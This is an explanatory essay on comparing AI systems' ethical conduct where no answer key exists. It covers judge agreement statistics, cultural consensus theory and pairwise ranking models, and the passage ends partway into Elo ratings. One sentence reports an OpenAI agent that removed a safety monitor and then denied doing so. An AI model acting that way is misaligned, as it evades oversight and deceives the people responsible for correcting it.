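# Comparing two AI systems' ethical conduct when there is no ground truth

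## What is being compared when there is no answer key?

AI evaluation means giving AI systems the same questions or tasks and judging their responses. In arithmetic, evaluators can mark each response against an answer key, also known as ground truth, which is a set of answers that everyone concerned accepts as correct. For ethical conduct there is often no answer key. People ask AI systems for help with family quarrels, illness, money and secrets, and competent, informed judges disagree on many such questions even after reflection. Evaluators still have to compare systems on these contested cases, for example when a hospital is choosing between two assistants for its patients, or when a developer wants to know whether a new model behaves better than the old one.

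Without an answer key, evaluators rely on judges, who may be people or other AI models. They often use a panel, a group of judges they pick for expertise or to represent a population. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different judges give the same scores to the same responses. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. A panel's scores can be reliable without being valid. For example, if ten judges all reward a gentle tone, they will agree closely, but an evaluator will learn little about ethics from their scores.

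In an invented case, a dying man has told his family that he wants no bad news. His daughter asks an AI system to help her write to him in a way that hides his prognosis. System A writes the message. System B first suggests that she ask her father what he wants to know. Ten ethicists read both responses. All of them understand the case correctly, but six prefer System B's response and four prefer System A's. The four point out that the father has already said what he wants. The six answer that people say such things in a bad week, and that he may want to settle his affairs if he learns how little time he has.

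### Three ways to lack an answer key

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts this task with mathematics, since models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". That description covers three different situations, and evaluation methods that suit one may make no sense in another.

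There may be no fact about which response is better. On some views in moral philosophy, nothing makes System B's response better than System A's apart from what people value, and the ethicists value different things. If so, their six-to-four split is all there is to measure, not a measurement error. Aggregate scoring, which gives an answer credit in proportion to how many panel members chose it, fits this view well because System B gets 50% more credit than System A without anyone having to claim that its response was right. Methods that only record preferences don't require a moral fact either, as long as the evaluator reports the result as a preference.

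There may instead be a fact that nobody can establish. Each ethicist's judgment is then like an imperfect measurement of the same quantity, so it makes sense to pool them. Suppose that each ethicist independently picks the better response with probability *p*, and that both responses are equally likely beforehand to be the better one. If the six are right, the probability of this split is proportional to *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁴; if the four are right, it is proportional to *p*⁴(1 − *p*)⁶. The odds in favour of the six are the ratio of the two, (*p*/(1 − *p*))². The probability that the six are right is therefore 69% if *p* is 0.6 and 84% if *p* is 0.7. Ethicists who trained in the same tradition are not independent, so the real evidence is probably weaker. Treating judges as imperfect measures of a fact is what justifies majority labels, larger panels and a preference for expert judges. If there is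 no such fact, *p* and the calculation are meaningless.

The remaining possibility is that no one has the accepted authority to settle the question, whether or not it has a true answer. A final court of appeal can end a contract dispute even if its judges are mistaken, but no such court exists for the daughter's message. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) make this point most forcefully in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, where they describe ethical evaluation as an open-ended process of debate and dissent that an average of existing opinions cannot replace. Consulting ten more ethicists will not supply the missing authority. Public votes, panels that represent a population and published codes of conduct should therefore be judged by who took part and why others should accept the outcome.

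An evaluator can start without settling the philosophy. But readers cannot interpret a result such as "six of ten preferred System B" until they know which of these situations the evaluator assumes, because the result could be a report of taste, weak evidence or a ruling.

### Verdict, reasoning and conduct

Two systems can also differ in both their verdicts and their reasoning. The verdict is the action a system takes or recommends, such as writing the message or asking the father first. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) divides the reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those that conflict, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Comparing verdicts covers only the last step, which a system can reach by habit. System B may have noticed that the father's wish is open to interpretation,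 or it may attach a cautious suggestion to every request that mentions death. An evaluator could test this by changing the case so that the father answered exactly this question yesterday and repeated that he wanted to hear nothing. If System B still proposes asking him, habit is the likelier explanation.

Moral dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions, so *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025), a test of 1,000 dilemmas, grades how a model reasons, using lists of criteria written by experts. In about 59% of the cases the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to decide for itself as an autonomous agent.

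Conduct is what a system does for users or with tools, which can differ widely from what it says it would do. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A questionnaire about honesty could easily have missed that. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment that found a similar gap in people, who resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them as text than when they had to act them out in virtual reality. In the daughter's case, an evaluator could ask each system whether an assistant ought to write such a message, or could make the request as the daughter would and examine the response. Only the second procedure tests conduct, and it would test more of it if the system could also access her email account and send the message unasked.

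### Clear cases and contested ones

Nearly everyone agrees on some cases, for example that gratuitous cruelty and defrauding a pensioner are wrong. Evaluators can write an answer key for such cases without much philosophical worry, and a system that fails them has a serious fault. But these cases do little to distinguish two good systems. If both systems answer at least 995 of 1,000 clear cases correctly, their scores can differ by at most half a percentage point, even if they would treat the daughter very differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes the related complaint that many of the examples OpenAI added to its rules in October have overdetermined answers and give little guidance in difficult cases.

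A test made only of contested cases may not distinguish a callous system from a considerate one, because where either verdict is defensible, both may give defensible answers about equally often. Evaluators therefore need clear cases to exclude bad systems and contested cases to compare the rest.

### Majority labels as an answer key

Early large-scale tests of machine ethics used majority opinion as the answer key. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuition. Paid online workers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the team discarded those with low agreement. The team also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on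 whether the person telling the story was in the wrong, and the team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The best model of the time averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder version.

Even with that filtering, the key reflected the judgments of English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Indian annotators who took the everyday-morality test matched it 93.9% of the time, which Hendrycks and colleagues read as a sign of some disagreement between cultures. The team also collected about 1,000 long scenarios on which voters had split, and checked whether models were less certain about these than about clear ones. They measured the probability that a model would be more uncertain about a randomly chosen disputed scenario than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing would score 50%. Three models that had labelled between 85% and 90%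 of the ordinary everyday scenarios correctly showed limited ability to recognise disputed ones, scoring 56%, 58% and 69%.

A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations to predict people's moral judgements. On situations it had not seen, Delphi gave what the paper called the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, against 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), more carefully describes the 92.8% as agreement with the labels of crowdworkers, who were mostly educated, white Americans, and does not endorse those labels as correct. It also mentions a situation close to the daughter's, lying to protect a loved one's feelings, in which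 the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting loved ones.

Talat and colleagues object that a model of this kind can at best mimic the population that supplied its data, as it was at the time. They add that some of the labels are not ethical judgements. For example, Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which is sound advice about health. A higher match rate would not fix this failure of validity.

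Hendrycks and colleagues discarded split votes, so they never had to call a 60% view correct. An evaluator who wants contested cases in the test cannot do the same. Suppose the evaluator keeps the daughter's case and enters System B's response in the key because six of ten panel members preferred it. The entry now looks the same as one on which all ten agreed, and System A loses a full mark for a response that four competent judges would defend. A system that sides with the majority on every such case scores 100%, although four in ten panel members disagree with it each time. It can get that score without ever telling a user that another view exists.

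The label can also change depending on who is on the panel. If a large profession divides 60–40 and an evaluator draws ten members at random, the larger camp has a majority on the panel only 63% of the time. About 20% of such panels tie, and 17% produce the opposite label. The key also doesn't show why the four dissented. They may have doubted that the father has affairs to settle, or they may have accepted every fact and given more weight to his stated wish. More information could resolve the first kind of dissent but not the second.

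### Each system's own standard, or a common one

Developers have also written their own standards, which differ. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), published on 29 October, reorganises the company's guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected. Anthropic trains its Claude models using what it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between the two documents, with OpenAI setting out rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue.

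One option is to test each system against the standards its own developer published. *SpecEval* (2025) does this for several providers, and OpenAI released its own test, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. This method shows whether a company's models behave as the company promised, which is useful because OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. But it is a poor way to rank two systems, because a score of 90% against demanding rules is not on the same scale as a score of 95% against lax ones. The rules also change over time, and OpenAI attributes a small part of its models' apparent improvement to measuring older models against newer policies.

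A published standard also doesn't always yield a verdict. The revised Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, tells the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more deliberately. It also says not to treat a prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. System B's suggestion fits the first instruction. The second could justify System A's response, as could faithfulness to what the daughter asked for. The father is also affected, although he is not the user.

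The alternative is to judge both systems by a common standard. Deciding which behaves better requires one, but it may penalise a system for doing exactly what its developer said it would do. Someone also has to choose the standard, and there is no accepted authority to settle that choice. The criteria may favour a system trained with the same emphasis, whether on following rules or on good character. The ten ethicists are one such standard, and an evaluator who relies on them has to justify choosing those ten.

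## How far do judges of ethical questions agree, and what does their disagreement mean?

An evaluator who relies on ten ethicists can at least measure how often they agree. Low agreement is hard to interpret, because judges may disagree out of carelessness or because they hold different values. The evaluator should try to remove carelessness but report differences in values in the results.

### Measuring agreement

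Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. For a larger panel, evaluators average it over all pairs of judges. The measure does not correct for chance, so two judges who choose between System A and System B by tossing coins will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two judges sort cases into categories. Suppose that two judges compare the systems on 100 cases:

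| | Judge 2 picks A | Judge 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1 picks A** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **Judge 1 picks B** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 cases. But each picks A 60% of the time, so if their choices were unrelated they would still both pick A on 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and both pick B on 16% (0.4 × 0.4), which makes 52%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

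κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels.

Kappa falls when one category is much more common than the other. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, two judges both pick A on 85 and both pick B on 5, and each picks A on 90 overall. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is 0.44. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of models against professional codes of ethics, contains an extreme example. One label accounted for 98.2% of the human ratings of task quality, and kappa was 0.000 even though the pair of raters who agreed least matched 94.9% of the time. Likewise, if System A is plainly better than System B, most judges will pick it on most cases, and these lopsided choices may make kappa low despite the judges' wide agreement.

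Some researchers therefore add a coefficient that is less affected by uneven category sizes. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a collection of moralising passages, uses a kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias. With two categories, this kappa sets chance agreement at 50%, so the two examples above would score 0.40 and 0.80. An evaluator can avoid most misunderstandings by reporting the raw percentage agreement and the split between categories next to any kappa.

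Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and allows for missing ratings. On the 100 choices in the table it is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. It is more useful for ordered labels, because it can treat a near miss as less serious than a flat contradiction. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked physicians to tag whether a treatment decision promotes, violates or is neutral towards values such as patient autonomy. The physicians' tags matched 59.0% of the time, and alpha was 0.527. Of the mismatches, 83% were between "neutral" and one of the other tags, which alpha counts as smaller disagreements than "promotes" against "violates".

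The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, such as marks out of five for empathy. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses:

ICC = variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between judges + leftover variance)

In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters scored 252 AI answers about diabetic kidney disease. The correlation for empathy was 0.552 for a single rater and 0.860 for the average of all five. The 0.860 follows from the 0.552 by a standard formula, *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the single-rater figure and *k* the number of raters. Averaging makes the mean more stable even if the judges hold opposed views, so a high figure for the mean doesn't show that they agree. The average can stay at 3 without any judge giving a 3, for example if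 half of them always give 1 and the other half always give 5.

### How much do physicians, philosophers and models agree?

*Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024) compares physicians' answers with those of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each model wrote 416 multiple-choice questions on 52 topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual. Each model then answered all 1,248 questions, and twelve practising physicians each answered a random tenth of them. Physicians agreed with one another 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time. The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time, not counting their answers to questions they had written themselves.

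These are raw percentages, and their meaning depends on how many options the questions had. With four equally popular options, 55.9% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.41, but with two it would be 0.12. Soffer and colleagues suggest that the models' consistency could make them useful consultants in ambiguous cases, but agreement alone doesn't show this, because models trained on similar text may share the same habits, and in this study they also wrote the questions. The physicians were not ethics specialists, and all three models are now several generations old.

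There seems to be no exact replication with newer models, but two studies from 2026 come close. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 short yes-or-no dilemmas to five models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models agreed 79.0% of the time, close to the 2024 figure, with a kappa of 0.55. In 13 of the 19 cases where one model disagreed with the other four, that model was Llama-3-8B, which is much smaller. The researchers also examined seven cases in which every model had answered no, and in two of them the models' main justifications differed materially.

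Chandak and colleagues recruited 25 physicians in the United States, mainly through academic medical centres, whereas the previous study had none. Each physician chose between two medically reasonable recommendations in 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Agreement between the physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.244, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The team also put each case to twelve models ten times. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times on 82% of cases. How much a model's answers varied on a case was unrelated to how divided the physicians were, so consistent answers from a model don't show that physicians agree.

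Agreement depends heavily on the choice of cases. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, gave five physicians 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, and their kappa was 0.77. Some of these cases have a fairly settled professional answer. In one, the question is whether a surgeon may perform a non-emergency operation on a nine-year-old's broken elbow when only her teacher has come with her to the hospital. Three models had a kappa of 0.73 with one another, so both groups were reliable by the usual standard, but the models' kappas with the physicians' majority answer were only 0, 0.14 and 0.32.

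People can also agree on the facts of a case and disagree on the verdict. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92). But each pair of annotators agreed on which action was preferable only 65% to 69% of the time, with kappas of about 0.32 to 0.36. The paper calls this "moderate" agreement, though it would count as "fair" on the scale that Mugu and colleagues use.

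Specialist training in philosophy does not remove disagreement. In 2020, about 1,700 professional philosophers answered a question about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. 63% would divert it, 13% would not, and the rest gave another answer. When the only way to save the five was to push a man off a footbridge, 22% would push him and 56% would not. Two of these philosophers picked at random would give the same answer about 47% of the time in the first case and 41% in the second, even if all the other answers counted as one. Some of this disagreement may come from inconsistent judgement, since the order in which philosophers read such cases affects their judgements about as much as it affects other academics' judgements.

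### Telling error from a difference in values

According to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff distinguished random variation from systematic disagreement that depends on the material or the judges. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) turns a similar distinction into a statistical model. In simplified form, judge *i*'s answer to case *j* is:

answer = μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ* + error

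Here μ*ⱼ* is the view the judges share, δ*ᵢⱼ* is how far this judge's view departs from it, and the error is whatever stops the judge from expressing that view consistently. A coefficient computed from one round of answers cannot separate δ from error.

Suppose that in one profession, 60% of members always prefer System B's response to the daughter's request and 40% always prefer System A's. In a second profession, every member has a 60% chance of picking B each time, depending on mood. In either profession, two members picked at random will agree 52% of the time. If the evaluator asks again a month later, members of the first profession will all repeat their answers, but members of the second will repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

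**Asking the same judge again** is therefore the most direct way to separate inconsistency from stable differences between judges. If judges differed only through inconsistency, two judges would agree as often as one judge agrees with himself, so any gap between the two figures points to stable differences. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 online workers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks were about language rather than ethics, such as whether a message was offensive, and the team had picked texts on which earlier labellers disagreed. Workers agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with themselves 74.2% of the time. By this reckoning, inconsistency accounts for about 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement and stable differences for about 7. If workers remembered their earlier answers, they would have looked more consistent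 than they were, and the true share of stable differences would be even smaller.

People also sometimes change their answers when asked the same moral question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices twice in every session over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives matching answers on only 68% of repeat pairs. Two such people who hold the same view would also agree only 68% of the time, which an evaluator might mistake for moral disagreement.

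A changed answer isn't always a mistake. Some of the participants appeared to adopt simpler rules over time, while others seemed to vary at random. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which two people, when asked for their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Evaluators should ask judges why they changed their answers. They can also look for votes that are unusual for the person who cast them. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which deals with unstated premises in political arguments, treats such votes as the most likely to be inconsistencies.

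Checking the wording of a case can expose disagreements that arise because judges imagine different situations. Several people in the kidney interviews said they needed more information, and judges may fill such gaps differently. One ethicist may imagine that the dying father has already made his will, while another may imagine that he hasn't. The evaluator can state the missing fact and ask again. The evaluator can also reword a case without changing its substance, as Chandak and colleagues did with three models. Rewording changed less than 9% of the models' choices, compared with 3% when the team repeated the original text and 23% when it reversed the values at stake. Human judges who respond as strongly to rewording as to a change of substance are probably reacting to the phrasing.

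Having judges discuss a case and then vote again shows which disagreements survive an exchange of reasons. *MAFALDA* (2023), a test of whether models can detect fallacies, cites an earlier project on propaganda in which a reconciliation step raised agreement from 0.26 to 0.60. Agreement could rise like this because judges noticed things they had missed, or because they gave in to a confident colleague. Private votes before and after the discussion, with written reasons, help to tell these apart. Another private vote some weeks later shows whether the change lasted.

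**Finding stable groups of judges** requires many cases. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, but a grouping procedure can find clusters even in random answers. It is safer to form the groups using half of the cases and check whether they reappear in the other half. If the four ethicists who preferred System A's response give extra weight to a patient's stated wishes, they should tend to agree in other cases involving such wishes. Chandak and colleagues found a pattern of this type among physicians. They used each physician's 50 choices to estimate the weight given to autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm and justice. They could reject the hypothesis that all four had equal weight for 11 of the 25 physicians, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

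None of these tests is decisive. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that when judges repeat their own answers consistently but disagree with each other, they have different perspectives, while low consistency and low agreement together indicate ambiguity, difficulty or poor work. They then asked two experts to classify the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and their classifications did not explain the measured consistency. The team concluded that its experiment had failed to validate the scheme. The experiment was small, but it suggests that evaluators should measure directly whether judges repeat their answers, and not trust anyone's impression of why a case divides people.

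### Do the judges share one set of answers?

Cultural consensus theory formally tests whether a group shares a set of answers and, if it does, infers what those answers are. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) devised it in *Culture as Consensus* for anthropologists, who often don't know the right answers to their own questions about a culture. It extends the calculation that pooled the ten ethicists' judgments as imperfect measures of a single fact, by estimating how good each judge is from the answers alone.

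The theory makes three assumptions. One answer key applies to everyone, people answer independently of one another, and each person has the same competence on every question. Competence, *D*, is the probability that a person knows the answer. Someone who doesn't know it guesses among the *L* options. Two people can then match because both know the answer, or because at least one of them guesses and happens to match the other. Adding up the possibilities gives:

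probability of a match = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂) / *L*

Rearranging this turns the observed match rate *M* into an estimate of the product of the two competences:

*D*₁*D*₂ = (*LM* − 1) / (*L* − 1)

Estimating each judge's competence takes at least three judges, because two give only one equation with two unknowns, while three give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions judges 1 and 2 match 86% of the time, judges 1 and 3 match 72.5%, and judges 2 and 3 match 70%. The products of their competences are then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *D*₁² = 0.81, so judge 1's competence is 0.9, judge 2's is 0.8 and judge 3's is 0.5. With more judges the equations rarely fit exactly, so a statistical procedure finds the values that fit best.

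The last step estimates the answer key by giving more weight to the more competent judges. Including lucky guesses, these three judges give the keyed answer with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75. If judges 1 and 2 say yes and judge 3 says no, there is a 98% chance that the keyed answer is yes. If judge 1 says yes and the other two say no, there is only a 59% chance that it is no. A simple majority vote would count these results equally because both are two-to-one splits.

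Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competences estimated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from it, and the method recovered all but one of the answers. The exception was a question on which most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton. The team calculated that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to classify 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence.

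All this depends on the judges having a common answer key, which the method can check. If they have one, a single competence figure for each judge should reproduce the whole table of pairwise agreement. The researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for the few underlying quantities that best account for such a table. The first factor should be positive for every judge and explain several times as much variation as the second. In Guatemala, 24 people classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%. When 23 people classified the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. The researchers analysed the other 12 separately, in case they formed their own culture, but again found no single dominant factor. They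 concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

"Several times as much" is a rule of thumb. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose checking instead how well the estimated key and competences predict each person's answers. With either test, the ethicists would have to answer a few dozen cases, because their six-to-four split on the daughter's request gives no information about whether they share a key.

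If the panel failed the test, the evaluator could not justify merging its answers into a single key. Passing would show only that the ethicists share a set of answers, and a whole group can share a mistake, as with *Spartacus*. The word "competence" is also risky in ethics, because a lone dissenter with a coherent moral view would get a low score, and so less weight, merely for disagreeing with the rest.

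### When low agreement is a finding

Low agreement among judges is a defect in the comparison when individual judges are inconsistent. A judge who prefers System B on Monday and System A on Thursday, and cannot say why, adds noise that clearer cases or more careful judges would reduce. But if judges repeat their answers and still disagree after reading the same facts and hearing each other's reasons, low agreement is a finding that the two systems differ on a question that divides competent people, which a hospital choosing between them would want to know.

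Standard quality control can erase that result. In *Krippendorff's alpha*, the data-labelling company Appen advises clients not to use labels with an alpha below 0.667, and to revise the guidelines and relabel. This is sensible when the task is to find the cars in a photograph. In the case of the dying father, the revised guidelines might tell judges to treat a patient's stated wish as binding. Agreement would rise because whoever wrote the guidelines had settled the disputed question, and the scores would reflect that person's view instead of the ten ethicists' own judgments. Appen also suggests recalculating alpha without each annotator in turn, and treats a jump as a sign that the omitted annotator is poorly calibrated. On contested cases, the person whose removal raises alpha may be the only panel member who holds a minority view. The evaluator should check whether that person answers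 consistently before dropping them.

Models can be trained to agree in the same way. After finding low agreement between models and physicians, Mugu and colleagues revised their prompts until the number of differing answers stopped falling, which raised the kappas to between 0.73 and 0.82. The revisions brought the models closer to the majority of five physicians on those 44 cases, but provided no new evidence that the majority was right.

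There is still a good argument for training judges. Untrained judges may misunderstand the scale or use words differently, which makes it hard to tell which of their disagreements are about values. In *The Moralization Corpus*, experts agreed with one another more than other groups of labellers did on which passages were moralising, a task where understanding the project's definition matters. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) distinguishes prescriptive labelling, in which people apply a rule someone else set, from descriptive labelling, in which they report their own view. Training judges to a common standard is appropriate for prescriptive questions, such as whether a response mentioned the father's wish. For descriptive questions, such as whether System B was right to suggest asking him, training should only make sure that everyone has understood the case.

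An evaluator can ask the same panel both types of question as long as the results are kept separate. The ten ethicists might agree almost perfectly that only System B raised the possibility of asking the father, but split six to four on whether it should have. A single agreement coefficient for both questions would average the two figures and hide the disagreement that matters to the hospital.

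## How do pairwise choices become a ranking?

Each of the ten ethicists chose between two responses instead of marking each one out of ten. Evaluators of AI systems often collect judgements this way, which is known as pairwise comparison, and use a statistical model to turn the choices into a score for each system. Psychologists first applied the method to moral questions almost a century ago.

### Why ask which is better?

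Judges use a scale from 1 to 10 in different ways. A lenient ethicist may give 8 to a response that a severe colleague would give 5. If the lenient one marks System A and the severe one marks System B, System A will lead by three points even if the responses are equally good. If each ethicist compares both responses, leniency raises both and cancels out. One person's moods cancel out in the same way. The psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that someone in a generous mood will think better of both handwriting samples in a pair.

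Education researchers use the same idea to mark essays, and call it comparative judgement. Markers read many pairs of essays and pick the better one in each. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012), argue that it doesn't matter where a marker would place each essay on a scale, as long as markers judge by shared criteria. People judging ethics often don't share criteria. The four ethicists who preferred System A's response give more weight to the father's stated wish than the other six do. This is a difference in criteria rather than harshness, so comparison does not remove it.

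The act of comparing also contributes less to the method's advantage than its supporters tend to suggest. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), used ordinary marks that 17 examiners had each given to 150 exam essays to create artificial comparisons, counting the essay with the higher mark as that examiner's choice. The resulting scores predicted the students' other English results about as well as scores from real comparisons did. Most of the benefit seems to come from collecting many judgements of each essay and correcting for how severe each examiner is, and evaluators can do both with ordinary marks. *Marking reliability studies 2017* also found no method definitively better at producing a reliable rank order.

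Comparison can also take longer than marking. In the data that Benton and Gallacher used, one comparison took about 3.5 minutes and marking one essay took about 7. But each essay went through about 13 comparisons, and each comparison covered two essays, so judging took roughly 23 minutes per essay. De Vrindt, Tack and Van den Noortgate (2025) report that a reliability of 0.7 usually requires 10 to 14 comparisons per essay.

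A bare choice also doesn't record how strongly a judge prefers one system, or why. A judge who finds System B slightly better casts the same single vote as a judge who finds it vastly better. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) told their markers that gut instinct was fine and that they didn't need to justify their choices. That saves time with essays, but an evaluator who gave ethicists the same instructions for the daughter's request would never learn why they disagreed.

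### Thurstone's scale

Thurstone saw that the size of a majority carries information about distance. If 90% of judges think one crime worse than a second, and 55% think the second worse than a third, the first two must lie much further apart in seriousness than the last two. To measure the distance, he supposed that each item has a typical value and that a judge's impression of it varies around that value in a bell curve. The judge picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version, where all impressions vary equally and independently:

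*S*₁ − *S*₂ = 1.414 *σz*

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the positions of the two items, *σ* is the spread of impressions of a single item, and *z* is the point on the standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the observed share of votes. *z* is 0.13 for a 55% majority and 1.28 for a 90% majority, so two items are about ten times as far apart with a 90% majority as with a 55% majority.

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago which offence was more serious in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offences. He said he was measuring how serious the students judged the offences to be, and that their judgments could be quite wrong by an objective standard. The scale he built from their choices fitted those choices fairly well. For example, it predicted that 83% of the students would call seduction worse than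 forgery, and 82% did. A few predictions were off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

In Thurstone's direct vote, 56% of the students called homicide more serious than rape. His fitted scale put rape first, because it also used the votes comparing each of these offences with the other 17. Thurstone thought unreliable data might explain the reversal. Whatever the explanation, a fitted ranking can contradict the direct vote, and a hospital choosing between only two assistants should give the direct vote more weight.

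To combine votes from many people, Thurstone had to assume that their impressions form a single bell curve. He considered this safe if the group "is not split in some curious way" over particular features of the items. But contested moral cases often split a panel this way.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model in 1952, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Each system has a positive strength, λ, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

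P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

Writing each strength as λ = *e*ˢ gives an equivalent form in which the scores subtract:

ln [P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)] = *s*_A − *s*_B

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win for A. Evaluators estimate the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable.

Suppose judges compare Systems A and B 200 times, across many cases, and prefer A in 120. If *p* is the probability that A wins, the log-likelihood of these votes is 120 ln *p* + 80 ln(1 − *p*), apart from a constant. It is highest when 120/*p* = 80/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.6, the same as A's win rate. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the log-odds are 0.405. With two systems, the model estimates one quantity from one observed proportion, so the log-odds are just the win rate on a different scale.

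The model becomes useful when there are many systems and judges have compared only some of the pairs. Then, as Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, explain, a win rate depends on the quality of the opponents. Here is an invented set of results for four systems:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | A wins 60 |
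| B and C | 100 | B wins 75 |
| D and C | 100 | D wins 75 |

The model ranks A above D, even though D has won 75% of its comparisons and A only 60%. A table of win rates would put D first, but it would not account for D having faced only C, the weakest system. B and D have identical records against C, so the model gives them equal scores. Because A beats B, the model scores A above both and predicts that A would win 60% of comparisons with D, although the two have never been compared. This prediction assumes that one score per system is enough to explain everyone's choices, which may not hold if judges have different values.

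*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of public AI rankings, notes that the model also requires comparisons to link every pair of systems, either directly or through other systems. If judges had never compared B with C, the votes would not show how A compares with D.

### Elo ratings and why the order of votes matters

Leaderboards usually present these scores on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. The expected score of A against B is:

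*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

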